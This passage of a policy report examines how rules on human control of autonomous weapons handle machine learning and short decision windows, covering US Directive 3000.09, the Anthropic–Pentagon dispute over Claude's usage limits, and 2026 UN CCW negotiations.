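The agreed tests could require no new errors on the regression library and no errors on 3,000 unseen images of civilian vehicles, including some that resemble the new disguise. The military disadvantages are the preparation required and the delay whenever the enemy does something outside the range, such as switching from tanks to missile-carrying lorries. The legal weakness is that the range describes only the changes engineers intend, while retraining can alter other behaviour too. Limiting how much the network's numbers may change does not solve this, because even a small change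 can reverse the label on a borderline case. The reliability of the approval therefore depends on the tests, and someone independent of the engineers should choose the images that resemble the disguise.

This is still the most workable of the three for the tyre problem, because it lets lawyers consider the difficult questions before the emergency. It suits in-situ learning less well. A drone in flight cannot test each change on 3,000 images and have a lawyer review it, so any advance approval would have to be limited to functions with little effect on whom the weapon harms, such as saving battery power.

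The third possibility is to forbid learning in operation, so that the deployed version stays the same as the tested one. Militaries would appear to lose little at present, since no fielded weapon is publicly known to learn in operation. They could lose more if drones have to operate for long periods without a communications link against opponents who change their methods during a mission. Even under a ban, a version retrained between missions would still need approval before the next one.

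Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, objects that such restrictions could lead to more deaths. She argues that a learning weapon may one day comply with the law better than people do, and could have the explicit goal of minimising civilian harm. She would judge it by how predictably it complies, not by how closely a person controls it. But a weapon can learn to avoid harming civilians only if it gets feedback on whom it has harmed, and armed forces often take weeks to establish that or never do. Until they can supply that feedback quickly and accurately, people on the ground can make better use of it by retraining the weapon than the weapon could by learning in flight.

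A ban on in-situ learning also has a legal weakness, because it can make an old approval look permanent even though the conditions in which the frozen recogniser operates change. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to watch for changes in the environment or the design that call for more testing. Legal approvals could work the same way and lapse when the conditions they were based on change, even if the software has not.

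## National and international rules on human control

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Few other rules on human control deal with learning so directly, and hardly any specify how much time a person must have to stop an attack.

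### The American directive

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by approving every target or by choosing an area, a time and a type of target hours before launch. Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement varies with the situation.

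One of the factors is the time available to engage. Considering time is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, but it also means a faster weapon may have to meet a lower standard. The directive sets no minimum time for a person's review.

The Pentagon's directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a retrained weapon needs a new review depends on what they approved. Monthly retraining may be allowed if the approval covers any tank recogniser that passes certain tests, but if it covers only one version, the first update that noticeably changes the weapon's behaviour may need a fresh review. The directive does not forbid weapons from learning during use, but a weapon that learned in flight could change beyond what was approved without anyone submitting the change for review. Human Rights Watch (2023)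 urged the Pentagon to make these reviews transparent and to limit waivers. Without that transparency, outsiders cannot tell which changes are substantial enough to require a new review.

Weapons with the shortest decision windows can skip the senior review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels against urgent or massed attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is not urgent. In both cases the targets must be objects, not people, and the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement still apply.

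The exemptions make sense for a ship's close-in gun, but they would probably also cover a Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode, with an operator able to stop it. Although the battery's intended targets are missiles, Patriot batteries killed three airmen in 2003.

### Pressure to move faster

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review of it. The deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

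Meanwhile, the department has been trying to adopt AI faster. In a January 2026 memo, it promised an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project will also try out a purchasing process based on rapid testing and fielding. Fast fielding delivers corrections for known faults sooner, but it leaves less time to find new faults.

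Bloomberg reviewed the Pentagon's unpublished revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account. The doctrine expects a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. It states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

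The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the reply describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a Phalanx gun in automatic mode already fires without human approval. The Pentagon may not count it as AI because it follows fixed rules, so the reply is weaker evidence of human control than it sounds.

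The directive calls for a new review when a weapon's surroundings change substantially, but that rule does little unless someone monitors the weapon in service and notices the change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, KJZZ reports. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

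### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit autonomous weapons through its terms of use for Claude. According to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

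Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, but argued that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better software might one day resolve that objection.

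On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In his formal decision on 3 March, Hegseth called Claude's continued use a "significant supply chain risk" and found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

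The government had based the designation on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the designation under one law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers "any person", and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive.

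The majority based its reasoning on how Anthropic trains Claude, holding that training it not to perform certain tasks amounts to manipulating the product's design and operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" further changes that would stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

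Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled since.

Neither ruling settled whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude could safely control one. The Pentagon's concern has a practical basis, because a buyer cannot read or remove a trained restriction as it could a line of code, and the supplier's next version may behave differently. But a restriction the supplier has announced is easier to plan around than a fault nobody has found.

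The Pentagon and Anthropic may not have disagreed much about present practice, since the Pentagon says that people are always in the loop and Anthropic objected to weapons that leave them out. They disagreed about who should decide on future uses. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite this policy, so "all lawful uses" would leave the decision to the department. Other suppliers also have less freedom to set terms now. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

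### What governments and the Red Cross want

In a 2018 paper for the CCW expert group, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it wanted the talks to address. Such a weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, and kills regardless of conditions or targets. The fifth characteristic is "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

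China's paper is unusual among the major powers' positions because one of its five characteristics, "evolution", describes in-situ learning. The term does not cover retraining between missions. The paper appears to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics, in which case an off switch would be enough to exempt it, even if nobody could press the switch in time. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that had called for new law, but "on use only", which would leave China free to develop such weapons.

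According to Anews, the ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A predictability test covers more than China's criterion does. A weapon that learns in flight could fail it, and so could a frozen recogniser used in snow if it was never trained on snow. The test also works at any speed, because someone has to make the prediction before launch. But a treaty would have to define what must be predictable. A commander who knows that a recogniser mistakes one bus in a hundred for a military truck can predict the average number of mistakes but not which bus the weapon will hit.

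A ban on targeting people is easier to state and applies whether or not a weapon learns and however fast it acts. But it would not protect the passengers of a bus that the weapon has labelled a truck, because the weapon would be targeting a vehicle.

The United States holds that existing law is enough. Attackers must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. These duties still apply when the technology changes, whereas a technical definition might become outdated. The law scholar Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, sees nothing in the law of war that necessarily prohibits some degree of reliance on machines. However, because the duties are general, each government decides how much testing a retrained weapon needs and how many seconds its supervisor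 should have. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct to add some detail, but few states supported it.

Russia also opposes binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In November 2026, it reportedly objected to the wording of the mandate for further talks, and these objections had little to do with learning or speed.

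### The elements agreed in September

According to a UN document, the expert group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. A UN transcript records the group's chair later telling the committee preparing the Review Conference that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the number of states as 128 and notes that the text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement.

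The group addressed learning and speed in its drafts. The chair's April 2026 draft, quoted in JURIST, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States would have to ensure that a weapon's effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled" and that its "mission parameters" cannot "significantly be modified by the system". They would also have to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" and that it stays within "a defined perimeter". The group may have removed some of these phrases by September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report heavily watered down.

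The phrase about mission parameters comes closest to a rule on in-situ learning, but learning could change what a weapon attacks without breaking it. Suppose a weapon is set to attack tanks in one valley for two hours, whenever its recogniser gives a probability above 0.90. At launch the recogniser gives a tractor 0.88. After an hour of learning from its own labels, it gives the same tractor 0.91, and the weapon attacks. The valley, the two hours, the category "tank" and the threshold are all unchanged. Retraining by engineers between missions would not break the rule on parameters either, because the system has not modified itself. The requirement to anticipate effects would cover the tractor case better.

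The word "timely" leaves a similar gap. If a weapon fires half a second after detecting a target, a person can deactivate it in time only before the target appears. A survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, cited in JURIST, shows that other proposals range from a power to cancel or suspend an attack, through "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control "at all times". Only a standard like "sufficient time for deliberation" would require an armed force to compare the time available with the time a person needs. Requiring direct control at all times would outlaw automatic missile defences that navies have used for decades.

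### The Review Conference of November 2026

By August more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. When the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline and a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

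Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed in closed sessions. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term few seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft no longer contained either phrase.

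States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Anews reports that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

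The new mandate is a small step forward from earlier ones. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. From 2023 they had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument. But any state can still block the result in 2028.

States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty outside the CCW could have stricter wording, but it would bind only the states that joined, and some might later leave. European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats (Al-Monitor, 2026). A government that feared a neighbour's faster weapons would have a similar reason to withdraw from a treaty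 on autonomous weapons.

### Three proposals and very short windows

Most proposals for human control rely on approval of each attack, a power to abort, or limits on area, duration and target type. The window model gives a rough estimate of how well the first two work. Suppose a defensive system raises 100 alarms, 90 for real missiles and 10 false. Suppose also that a person takes 30 seconds on average to review an alarm, and always judges correctly if they finish in time.

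| Decision window | Real missiles not engaged if each shot needs approval | False alarms fired at if a person can only abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 87 of 90 | 9.7 of 10 |
| 15 seconds | 55 of 90 | 6.1 of 10 |
| 60 seconds | 12 of 90 | 1.4 of 10 |
| 1 hour | Almost none | Almost none |

Requiring **approval of each attack** makes the defence nearly useless when there is only one second to spare. Even if the crew took just five seconds per review, the defence would still fail to engage 74 of the 90 missiles. Armies would therefore either refuse such a rule for tank and ship defences or ignore it in combat. The rule does little to hinder a strike planned an hour ahead, provided there are enough reviewers for the number of targets.

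A power to abort keeps the defence working, but it stops almost no mistakes when a person has only one second to use it. It also needs a communications link, so nobody can abort a drone that flies for ten minutes without a radio, even though there is enough time to do so. A strict duty of timely deactivation would prohibit drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, unless states accepted a built-in timer as deactivation.

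Limits set in advance do not depend on how much time a person has to intervene. A commander can restrict a tank's defence system to objects approaching it at rocket speed, and can keep soldiers and civilians out of the area where fragments would fall. Within those limits the weapon still fires at every false alarm, so the limits have to make false alarms rare and their consequences small. That is feasible around one vehicle or a ship at sea, but much harder in a town.

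Limits on duration and area also keep their meaning when engineers retrain the target-recognition software, but a limit to "military vehicles" may not. To keep its meaning, that limit would have to specify an error rate, such as less than 1% for civilian vehicles, that every new version must meet in testing. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by making the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures.
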